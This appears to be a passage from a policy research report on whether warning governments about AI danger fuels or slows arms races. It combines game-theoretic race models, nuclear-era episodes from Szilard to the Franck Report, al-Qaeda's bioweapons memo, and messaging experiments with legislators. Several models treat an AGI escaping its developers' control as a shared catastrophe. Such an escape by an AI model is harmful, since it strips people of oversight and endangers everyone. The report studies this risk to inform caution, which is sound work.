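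A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out how cautious teams would be when no team could do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to 1. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If every team knows every team's capability, only the gap between the two strongest teams matters, and the leader chooses a safety level of that gap divided by e.

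The leader's formula follows from how much safety the second team would give up to win. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team must cut its own to 0.3 to catch up, which gives it an expected value of 0.3. Losing is also worth 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6), so the second team has no reason to go lower. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by overtaking it.

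Information about rivals can therefore raise or lower the risk. Suppose two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2, have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. If each also knows the other's, the leader chooses 0.3, and the chance is 70%. But if the capabilities are 1.9 and 0.4, the chance falls from 5% to zero when both teams know them, because the second team can't catch up even if the leader takes full precautions.

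The next table gives the chance of disaster averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, worked out from the formulas.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, total ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge of them. Making rivals' capabilities public increases the danger when the teams are bitter enemies and capability matters a lot. It can reduce the danger when enmity is lower and cutting corners matters more, as in the last row. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information in the second kind of race, and to keep it private when capability matters more or enmity is higher.

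In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" could describe AI researchers as close to total ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores when they release a model, so the choice is mostly between the other two conditions. Defence briefings could also change the number of teams. If a briefing persuades a ministry to start its own project, a race between two teams becomes a race between three, which in the table raises the risk more than publishing everyone's capabilities does.

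### When luck also decides the winner

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a number called decisiveness, which sets how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A team that leads by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and about 65% of the time when it is 6.

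Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a team gains more by cutting corners. It also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer when decisiveness is below 6 and riskier when it is above 6. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot and two evenly matched rivals gain little by cutting corners, so learning that they are close does less harm.

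These results help show which capability messages are dangerous. Telling officials that whoever comes second loses everything raises their enmity, which in the model means the cost of losing. The race will also seem more decisive to them if they are told that a lead of a few months will settle it. The broad message often includes both claims. A speaker who accurately describes a rival's progress but doubts that a small lead would be decisive may do much less harm.

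Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret and avoided setting off a race with its rivals.

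Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the missile race might not have happened if the Soviet leaders had proved their claims, because a state that knows it is far behind tends to give up. The evidence for this is weak. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, and the United States responded to that proof of Soviet ability by speeding up its own satellite programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain this by saying the two countries were close in the space race. But American officials received both signals at the same time, so it is hard to separate the effects of the boast from those of Sputnik, and the cases illustrate the model's logic without testing it.

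### Do announcements make rivals race harder?

If rivals are already going as fast as they can, news about a competitor can't speed them up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, once thought that announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a 2025 post on the blog of his organisation, the AI Futures Project, he instead expected them to be "racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He also expected the Chinese Communist Party to find out what American developers were doing even if the American public did not. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project had stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

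In the terms of the race models, Kokotajlo was saying that the main rival already has the public information. If so, keeping a milestone secret mostly hides it from people at home, including the legislators who are supposed to oversee the work. This strengthens the case for briefing legislators, since a leak does little extra harm if the foreign rival has good spies.

Kokotajlo's argument, like Baum's that officials had already heard about runaway AI, is weaker for those who know less, such as a smaller state or another American company. It also assumes that rivals are already racing as hard as they can. If they were, even an open call to race, such as the 2024 recommendation to Congress for a Manhattan Project for AGI, could not have made China speed up. Kokotajlo was giving his own judgement, and he changed his mind about how hard rivals would race anyway, which is hard for outsiders to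 measure.

### When the message is about danger

The racers in Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models know exactly how dangerous each shortcut is, so they would learn nothing from a warning. Both models deal only with information about capabilities, while advocates mostly want to tell officials about danger.

A small change to Armstrong's model shows what a danger message might do. Suppose two teams differ in capability by 0.3, know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 0.5. Suppose also that both think cutting corners is half as dangerous as it is, so that a project with no precautions seems to have a 50% chance of success. The second team then drops all its precautions to win, the leader can't choose a safety level above 0.3 without losing, and the true chance of disaster is 70%. If both teams understand the real danger, the second team won't go below a safety level of 0.3, so the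 leader can choose 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

With an enmity of 1, the same warning has no effect. The second team gets no value from a rival's success, so the leader still has to choose 0.3, and the chance of disaster stays at 70%. The warning also works only if both sides believe it. If only the leader's officials do, the second team will still drop its precautions, and the leader must either stay at 0.3 or risk losing. An advocate who convinces everyone at one country's defence ministry may therefore not make the race safer.

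*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic result. It models two countries deciding whether to deploy AGI first. The winner gets the prize and bears the cost of deployment, but if the AGI escapes control, both countries suffer the same catastrophe. Because a country's loss from the catastrophe is the same whether it goes first or second, the loss cancels out when the country compares the two options, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when the countries deploy.

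Suppose deployment costs 1, the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and the loser gets no share of the prize. Under Tan's formulas, a country will race for any prize worth more than 2. If the catastrophe would cost 10, deployment has a positive expected payoff only when the prize is worth more than 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region", where a country races even though it expects to lose by deploying. If the catastrophe would cost 100, the region stretches from 2 to 102. In this example, convincing officials that the catastrophe would be ten times worse doesn't slow the race, though it shows them that racing is a losing bet for a wider range of prizes.

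A warning can even speed up the race if officials think their own side is more careful than the other. Suppose they give themselves a 50% chance of deploying safely and their rival only 40%, and rate the harm of a catastrophe at 5. The prize needed to make them race then falls from 2 to 1. If they rate the harm at 10, it falls to zero, and they would deploy first even for a worthless prize, to stop the rival from doing so. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". By this reasoning, officials who fully accept a warning can still be the wrong audience for it.

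Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive, so greater destruction gives it more reason to wait. In the AGI model, holding back offers no protection because the rival deploys anyway. The result depends heavily on that assumption. If one country's delay led the other to delay too, both would have more time for safety research, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon gives the opposite result for countries that have not yet started to race. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of going first.

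Restraint can also make sense in two models from 2026. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) compares racing with a moratorium and gives a racing country a safety level of 0.85, against 1 for a country that pauses. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If two countries are evenly matched, the safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, and a disaster is worth zero, then each country can expect 1 − W/2 when both pause. A country that races can expect at most 0.85, even if it is certain to win. Pausing together is therefore better for both when W is below 0.3. But if officials believe the winner takes everything, they will put W at 1, so a joint pause will seem worth only 0.5 and racing will look attractive. A speaker who stresses the prize as much as the danger may therefore cancel out the case for a pause.

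*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) starts from a call by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to slow AI development so that safety work can catch up. It models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. In the pattern it describes, the follower always races. The leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. When the firms are level, both race if they are far beyond the safe level and otherwise pause. If governments behave in the same way, a warning is more useful to the leader than to the follower, and may come too late for evenly matched rivals already far past the safe level.

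How much danger officials would accept also depends on what they fear would happen if they came second. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that they could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. This matches the models' results at high enmity. Advocates who want a danger message to lead to caution should therefore also give officials reason to think that they could live with a rival's success, or that the rival would stop if they stopped. In a briefing, evidence that a rival is willing to pause may encourage more caution than a more frightening account of the catastrophe.

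### Governments as single players

All these race models treat each government or firm as a single player with one set of goals. A real defence ministry has offices that disagree, and a warning may matter mainly because it changes which of them wins the argument. Farrell and Gibbons model two offices with different goals, but each acts alone and neither can overrule the other. Their model also has no foreign rival.

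In the earlier example, the adviser could not speak honestly to both offices because the competition office's crash programme would lower his payoff by 3, more than the 2 he would gain from the safety office's delay. Suppose the safety office has to approve any crash programme and, after hearing the warning, would block two out of three. The expected harm falls from 3 to 1, leaving a net gain of 1, so the adviser can now tell both offices the truth. If the competition office could instead overrule the safety office and cancel the delay, the warning would be worth even less than in the original example. The best message therefore depends partly on who can block whom inside the ministry, which an outside adviser may not know.

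## What governments and others did with warnings about earlier weapons

The physicists who warned about the atomic bomb left letters, telegrams and memoranda, so historians can trace who passed their messages on and who blocked them. Six episodes from 1939 to 1945 bear on briefings about AI, as does a 1999 memo in which a leader of al-Qaeda explained how he came to notice biological weapons. In each case, what the sender asked for matters as much as the warning, because a government that builds a bomb after a physicist urges it to has not misunderstood the message.

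### Szilard asks physicists to keep quiet

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and could be used to make a bomb. He patented the idea and gave the patent to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), this had almost no effect on what Britain did later. Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts for MIRI to see whether they held lessons for AI. Her conclusions appear in MIRI's *New report* (2015), though nobody had independently vetted them at the time. She could not tell whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, but it did neither.

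In December 1938, Otto Hahn in Germany discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium atom. Szilard was by then in New York, where he urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real.

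A chain reaction would work only if each split atom released enough neutrons to split others. In March 1939, groups in New York and Paris found that fission did release neutrons. Fermi still wanted to publish but accepted a majority vote against it. Szilard's friends then persuaded a laboratory in Washington, two leading British physicists and the editor of the main American physics journal to support withholding the results. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts. The main holdout was Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris.

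Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, and he feared that rivals would publish first and leave him without the money to develop nuclear power. The secrecy plan also seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Fermi wrote to him two days after Szilard's first letter without mentioning secrecy. Then an American news release wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had already announced the French result. Joliot-Curie's team cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late.

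A vote settled the matter at Columbia but could not bind a laboratory in Paris, a problem that resembles the unilateralist's curse. On 22 April 1939, the French team published its estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. Weart found that the article led a British physicist to warn his government and three German scientists to alert theirs in two separate letters. A week after the article appeared, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office began a nuclear project.

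Silence would probably not have delayed Germany for long. Ord points out that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction independently within about a week of one another. German physicists could have done the same. Withholding the neutron figures might have delayed them by months, though nobody can know.

Szilard's second attempt went better. In the spring of 1940, he persuaded colleagues to withhold several findings, including a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. That June, as France was falling, the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to screen American papers on fission before journals printed them. Ernest Lawrence, who led nuclear physics at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The government took no part in the screening. In April, Szilard had asked an official committee for help with secrecy, and an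 admiral at the meeting had suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Graphite is the usual example of what this secrecy achieved, though later work has weakened it. Fermi's group found that carbon would work in a reactor and kept the result secret, while German scientists concluded that it wouldn't and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought that publication might have changed the course of the war. But Soviet scientists published accurate measurements for graphite in a prominent journal, and the Germans don't appear to have noticed. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) found that both American and German scientists had used an incorrect value in their calculations, and stressed that the United States had exceptionally pure petroleum coke. Grace judged that Szilard had probably slowed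 the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much because the project was far behind for other reasons.

### The Einstein letter asked for action

The US armed forces heard about fission before the president did. In March 1939, Columbia's George Pegram telephoned the Navy and arranged for Fermi to brief its representatives. The Navy "expressed interest and asked to be kept informed", according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Scientists also approached the Army, but neither service gave any money, according to the US Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. These officers fit neither the "right ears" nor the "wrong ears" category, because they heard that a new kind of weapon might be possible and did almost nothing about it.

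Szilard and his friends then approached President Roosevelt. Albert Einstein signed a letter to him on 2 August 1939, and Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt unofficially, discussed it with the president in October. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, wrote that uranium might soon become an important source of energy and that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable. He pointed to signs of German interest and asked for regular contact between the government and the physicists, a supply of uranium ore and faster experiments.

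The letter was therefore a request for a programme as well as a warning, and Roosevelt partly granted it. This makes it a poor example of an official hearing about a danger and perversely deciding to build it. The government was also slow to act, although the history website Not Even Past describes the letter as "a master plan" for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, a civilian, with one Army officer and one Navy officer, which led to a basic programme of reactor research. By Ord's account, the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb up to late 1942 and $1.8 billion in the next three years.

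The United States would probably have built the bomb without the letter. Grace concluded that Briggs's committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein also argues that the letter was less central to the project than people think. Ord credits Szilard with the largest role in getting the government involved, but agrees that the committee was badly run and short of resources. The letter did lead to funding for some early experiments, which may have saved time later.

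According to the Nuclear Museum, Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to develop one. His warning had reached the right listener and been understood, but he regretted acting on a mistaken forecast of what a rival would do. Advocates who brief officials on another country's AI programme can make the same mistake.

### A memorandum that got what it asked for

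In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that an atomic bomb would need far less uranium than people had assumed. They sent their findings to a defence audience, the Committee for the Scientific Survey of Air Warfare (*Seeing a Super-Bomb*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013).

The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) presented the atomic bomb as both a danger and a capability. It called the bomb "practically irresistible" but warned that it would kill so many civilians that Britain might find it unsuitable. Frisch and Peierls had no information that anyone in Germany had thought of the bomb, but they considered it quite conceivable that Germany was building one, because the underlying data were public. No shelter would protect people effectively on a large scale, they argued, so the best reply was to threaten to respond with a similar bomb.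 They therefore urged Britain to start production "as soon and as rapidly as possible", even if it never meant to attack with the weapon.

Frisch and Peierls also saw that their warning could do harm if it spread. They asked for secrecy because "any rumour" connecting uranium separation with a bomb might set German scientists thinking along the right lines. Bostrom's term for this danger is an idea hazard. Frisch later explained why he had not dropped the subject: "We were at war, and the idea was reasonably obvious".

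Britain set up a uranium subcommittee in direct response to the memorandum, according to the Nuclear Museum. It became known as the MAUD Committee, and in July 1941 it reported that a bomb was feasible. The doubt about killing civilians had little visible effect on what followed. The committee estimated that a plant that could make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants cost more than 40 times as much, and an accurate estimate might have persuaded fewer people.

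Britain sent a copy of the report to Briggs in Washington, who filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and told Lawrence about the results directly. Meanwhile John Cairncross, a minister's private secretary who spied for Moscow, sent the Soviet Union a summary in September 1941. Ord notes that the Soviets therefore had it at about the same time as the American scientists, and perhaps slightly earlier.

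Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for Roosevelt, presented the British findings to him on 9 October 1941 and received a tentative go-ahead, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. The Einstein letter had not secured one. It is harder to say what would have happened without Frisch and Peierls. Another physicist had already warned the British government in 1939 and begun experiments, so somebody might have made the same calculation later. But the American programme had missed the central idea for two years until the British explained it. Of the nuclear warnings, theirs probably had the most effect on when somebody built a bomb.

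### Flyorov notices that the journals have gone quiet

American censorship kept fission results from the Soviet Union, but the absence of papers was noticeable. Early in 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for responses to his work on fission. He found none, and saw that well-known physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that the Americans were secretly building a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to start building one without delay.

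Ord dates the Soviet discovery of these missing names to 1940. That seems early, since Breit's committee began its work only that summer. But as he points out, it is not clear how the United States could have avoided giving itself away. Silence is safe only if the listener has no reason to expect anything else. In the cheap-talk example, an adviser who said nothing left both offices with the beliefs they already had. Flyorov, however, knew that physicists normally compete to publish, so the missing names changed his belief.

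Soviet analysts learned from a smaller gap in 1945. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that left out certain secrets. The first version mentioned a reactor problem that officials had meant to withhold, so they removed the sentence from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

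Flyorov asked for a bomb programme, and in September 1942 the Soviet government ordered work on uranium to resume. The programme was small, with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff by 1943. His letter probably did not cause the decision. Besides Cairncross's summary, several spies had reported by early 1942 that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb. Their reports would probably have led to a similar programme without his letter, although a physicist vouching for the idea may have made them easier to believe.

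The Soviet programme stayed small until after Hiroshima. Governments had hesitated because nobody knew whether a bomb would take years or decades, and a state that spent too little would lose its money and get nothing. The explosion proved that a bomb was possible, which had a far larger effect on Stalin's government than any letter, and it scaled up the programme immediately.

### Bohr asks two leaders to tell the Soviet Union

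By 1944, some of the scientists were worrying less about Germany than about an arms race with the Soviet Union. Bohr thought the Western allies should tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it and make them partners in controlling it. He feared that if the Soviets learned of the bomb only from its use, they would have no reason to trust the Western allies. Bohr was the most famous scientist of his time after Einstein, and he had access to both Roosevelt and Churchill.

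Bohr met Churchill in May 1944, and the meeting went badly. Ord writes that Churchill dismissed the plan out of hand because he opposed any public concessions, especially to the Soviets, but that Bohr convinced Roosevelt. Roosevelt was friendly when they met in August, but his later conduct casts doubt on whether he was persuaded. In September, he and Churchill signed a memorandum that rejected disclosure and called for inquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians. Churchill had been alarmed to learn that Bohr was corresponding with a Soviet physicist, although Bohr had shown the letters to British intelligence.

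Colleagues vouched for Bohr and he came to no harm, but his proposal went no further. He had faced what Bostrom calls a signalling hazard, because arguing for openness with Moscow made him look like someone who might share secrets with the Soviets on his own.

If the two leaders had agreed, they would have given away little, because Soviet spies already had access to the most advanced American work. Ord thinks the Cold War was well worth avoiding, but he doubts that anyone can say how much the plan would have helped, or whether it was wise given what was known in 1944. Refusing also had a drawback, because by early 1945 Moscow had learned that Britain and the United States were buying up the world's uranium, which was evidence that its allies were working against it.

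### The Franck Report asks for a demonstration

In June 1945, a committee of scientists at the University of Chicago, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck and including Szilard, wrote to the US Secretary of War. The Franck Report argued that secrecy could preserve the US nuclear monopoly for a few years at most. It warned that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island.

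In 1941, Roosevelt had reserved nuclear policy for a small committee, and Bush had told the physicists not to suggest policy ideas. In 1945, however, officials asked a scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton to look for a non-lethal demonstration that would make Japan surrender. The panel reluctantly concluded that there wasn't one. Its question was narrower than Franck's, which was mostly about the Soviet Union and the years after the war.

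Szilard tried again in July with a petition that he and 69 colleagues signed. It asked President Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had heard the full surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. It also asked him to weigh how using the bomb would affect an arms race. Neither Truman nor his Secretary of War saw it before Hiroshima. Ord writes that its main effect was to encourage General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, to act against Szilard and dismiss many of the signatories.

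Some of the resistance had nothing to do with military judgement. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, had told Szilard that the project had cost two billion dollars and that Congress would want to know what the money had bought. The physicist Edward Teller made a serious argument for using the bomb in war, suggesting that it might show people how terrible the weapon was and make nuclear peace more likely. Most of his colleagues expected wartime use to set a precedent for further use.

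A demonstration might have spared two cities, but it would probably not have prevented the arms race. The Soviet Union already had a programme, and an explosion in a desert would have shown that an atomic bomb was possible as clearly as the one over Hiroshima did.

### Al-Qaeda hears its enemies worrying

On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who had been reading a book on biological weapons, sent a memo about them to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. He wrote that despite the danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda had noticed them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easily people could make them. He then argued for starting a programme by listing the weapons' destructive power and the difficulty of defending against them, facts like those Western officials had given as reasons for alarm.

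René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, who described the memo in a 2009 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, suggest that US Defense Secretary William Cohen may have prompted this interest. In 1997, Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. A photograph of the broadcast was allegedly found in Afghanistan. Cohen was a defence official warning the public, rather than someone briefing defence officials, but everybody could hear him, including the group he had most reason to fear.

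The memo is unusual because an adversary described a warning's effect in his own words, but it is weak evidence that the warning caused the programme. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo. The structure al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s already included a committee on weapons of mass destruction, and in 1998 Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. Zawahiri was also recommending a project to a colleague, and the enemy's fear was a good argument for it. His memo fits an attention hazard better than a discovery, because the group already wanted weapons of this general kind and American alarm may have made one kind a higher priority.

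The programme that began the next month had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist could not get the materials he needed, complained about money, and lost Zawahiri's confidence in 2000. His replacement set up a laboratory in Kandahar, but al-Qaeda abandoned it when American-led forces invaded Afghanistan in October 2001. Malaysian police arrested the replacement that December. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been more advanced than intelligence agencies first estimated, but the programme never produced a weapon.

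The damage here was so limited because only one of Leung's two conditions for harm held. Al-Qaeda wanted biological weapons but lacked the skill to make them. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that it would be safe to brief a defence ministry with engineers, laboratories and a large budget. It is also only one outcome, and the same warnings might have done much more harm if the group had recruited a better scientist.

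### Did warnings lead to building, and pleas for restraint fail?

A comparison of the nuclear requests suggests a different explanation for these cases from the simple pattern they first appear to fit. In that pattern, leaders who heard about a rival's bomb built one, and leaders who heard a plea for restraint refused it.

| Message | Request | Would the listener have given up an advantage? | Response |
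|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard to Joliot-Curie, 1939 | Withhold results | Yes, over other laboratories | Refused |
| Einstein to Roosevelt, 1939 | Support research | No | A small committee |
| Frisch and Peierls to the air warfare committee, 1940 | Start production | No | A serious programme |
| Szilard and Breit to American physicists, 1940 | Withhold results | Some personal credit, but it kept Germany in the dark | Agreed |
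| Flyorov to Stalin, 1942 | Start a programme | No | A small programme |
| Bohr to Churchill and Roosevelt, 1944 | Tell the Soviet Union | Yes | Refused |
| Franck's committee to the Secretary of War, 1945 | Demonstrate the bomb first | Yes | Refused |

Bohr and Franck were also warning about a rival's weapon, because both expected the Soviet Union to build one. If such warnings were enough to make governments build weapons, theirs should have had a similar effect to Frisch and Peierls's, and if they led to caution, someone should have taken up Bohr's and Franck's proposals. Instead, leaders granted requests that strengthened their own side and rejected those that seemed to weaken it. Only the American physicists of 1940 clearly accepted restraint, and their restraint worked against an enemy.

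Seven requests can't prove this, and the two that governments refused differed from the others in more than what they asked for. Both came after the United States had built factories and hired more than 100,000 people. The Soviet bomb they warned about was years away, whereas a German bomb had seemed close in 1940. Bohr's plan also needed Stalin's cooperation, while Frisch and Peierls needed only the British government's. Any of these differences might explain the refusals.

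The first half of the pattern is also weaker than it looks. The Navy heard about the bomb in 1939 and did little, and Roosevelt's committee moved slowly for years even though he had read a letter signed by Einstein. Germany is an even clearer case. Its physicists showed in April 1942, three months before the Americans, that a self-sustaining reaction was within reach. Werner Heisenberg, one of the leading German physicists, later recognised that this result would have supported a case for a much larger programme. The physicists did not make that case, and the programme never got a working reactor. In these episodes, knowing that a terrible weapon was possible was rarely enough to make a government build it quickly, and an expert had to ask for a specific programme and keep asking.

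The request attached to a warning is one of the few things an advocate can easily control. An official who hears only that AI is dangerous and that a rival is working on it has to decide what to do, and wartime officials who heard similar warnings about earlier weapons usually decided to build them. A request that makes the listener's own forces safer, such as testing a system before relying on it, is more like the censorship of 1940 than like Bohr's plan. It should meet less resistance, but it will also do less about an arms race.

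Individual officials mattered in ways an outsider could hardly have predicted. Briggs filed away a report that a president later acted on, and Oliphant got round him by ignoring the proper channel. These events support Leung's doubt that a message would reliably travel up a hierarchy. They also show that a blocked message can get through if someone persists, whether it is useful or harmful.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

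Historians have studied these episodes closely because somebody built the bomb. Warnings that officials ignored and dangerous ideas that scientists quietly dropped leave fewer records, so these cases probably exaggerate how often a warning leads to a weapon. The cases also leave out successful restraint. In 1969, for example, President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme after scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, had argued against it. The United States had nuclear weapons and gave up little by stopping, so this case fits the explanation about advantage, but it also shows that a government can accept such advice even during the Cold War.

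The nuclear decisions all took place during a world war or on the brink of one. Frisch and Peierls could reasonably assume that a German bomb would fall on Britain. Ord lists the absence of total war and the larger role of companies and open academic research among the main differences between the bomb and newer technologies such as AI. In the race models, less hostility between rivals leaves more room for caution, so peacetime officials might listen more patiently to a warning like Bohr's. But peacetime also gives scientists less reason to send a memorandum like Frisch and Peierls's. Anyone who calls for a Manhattan Project for AI has to show that today's emergency is similar to that of 1940.

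The early nuclear warnings told their readers something new, since few officials in 1940 knew that an atomic bomb was practical. Most defence officials today have already heard large claims about AI, so a warning now is less likely to introduce the idea and more likely to affect how seriously they take it. In this respect, Zawahiri's memo is a closer parallel than the Frisch–Peierls memorandum.

The largest difference from AI is that an atomic bomb did what its owner wanted. It threatened the enemy, and its destructiveness made it seem more useful as a deterrent. None of the nuclear messages told a leader that he might lose control of his own weapon, so they provide no direct evidence about how officials respond to such a warning. The closest case was the Manhattan Project scientists' worry that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, including the people who set it off.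 The scientists settled the question among themselves by calculating that this would not happen, and the project continued. If they had calculated that it would, someone would have had to tell Roosevelt that no country could safely build the bomb, while Germany might still be trying.

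## Experiments, surveys and exercises: how officials and officers respond

Researchers can randomly assign people to receive different messages about AI and compare what they do, which is impossible for a historical case like the 1940 memorandum. Officials who look for a warning probably differ from those who avoid one, but when the messages are assigned at random, a later difference between the groups is probably due to the message.

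Researchers have run relevant experiments on state legislators, the American public, and military officers and cadets. Each covers part of what an advocate would want to know, but none tested whether warning defence officials that AI might escape control makes them want to slow down or speed up. Strategy games come closer, but they have no control group.

### Emails to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested how US state legislative offices respond when an outside group writes to them about AI. They worked with a leading AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices. Some offices received a story about AI, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also emphasised either technological competition or AI's ethical implications. Schiff and Schiff then measured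 how often offices clicked on links to more material and signed up for or attended a webinar.

Emails that told a story increased engagement by 34% compared with the control emails, and emails that gave expert information increased it by 28%. These are relative increases, so if 100 out of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email (an invented figure), about 134 would have responded to the story and 128 to the expert information. Offices engaged equally with the competition and ethics versions.

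These legislators paid as much attention to ethics as to competition. A speaker who opened a briefing with the race against China, thinking it the surest way to interest them, would have taken on the risks of that framing without getting any more attention than by opening with ethics.

Clicks don't show whether a message reached the right ears or the wrong ones, though. An office that wants stricter rules for AI and an office that wants to attract AI companies might both open the same link. A more engaging email also gets more people to react, so if a message does more harm than good, telling it as a good story increases the harm.

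Engagement with the stories and the expert information was higher in states with less experience of AI policy and in more professional legislatures. Schiff and Schiff did not assign these characteristics at random, so something else about the states may explain the differences. If the same pattern holds for defence bodies, a large ministry with its own AI office may be harder to interest than a small one that has barely considered the subject.

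An average can also hide different reactions within an audience, which can lead advocates to recommend a message for everyone when it works on only some. In another experiment, researchers emailed 6,509 state legislators, nearly 90% of the total, about childhood trauma and its effects on mental health. Some of the emails included figures on what the problem cost the legislator's own state. According to *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails—but only Democrats* (2022), the figures made only Democrats more likely to open the emails.

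AI may come to divide legislators in the same way. Early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan, but later events put that in doubt, so *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2025) surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states. Schiff and Schiff, in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe an experiment they ran in late 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT. Its subjects were state legislators, who don't oversee the Pentagon. The experiment therefore shows that outsiders can get officials to read about AI, but not what a member of a defence committee would do after reading.

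### Americans read about a race with China

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, also asked people which policies they wanted. Their survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults included a test of messages about an arms race, described in the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in autonomous weapons, cyber operations and other military uses. A control group read nothing more, and the others each read one of three short news articles.

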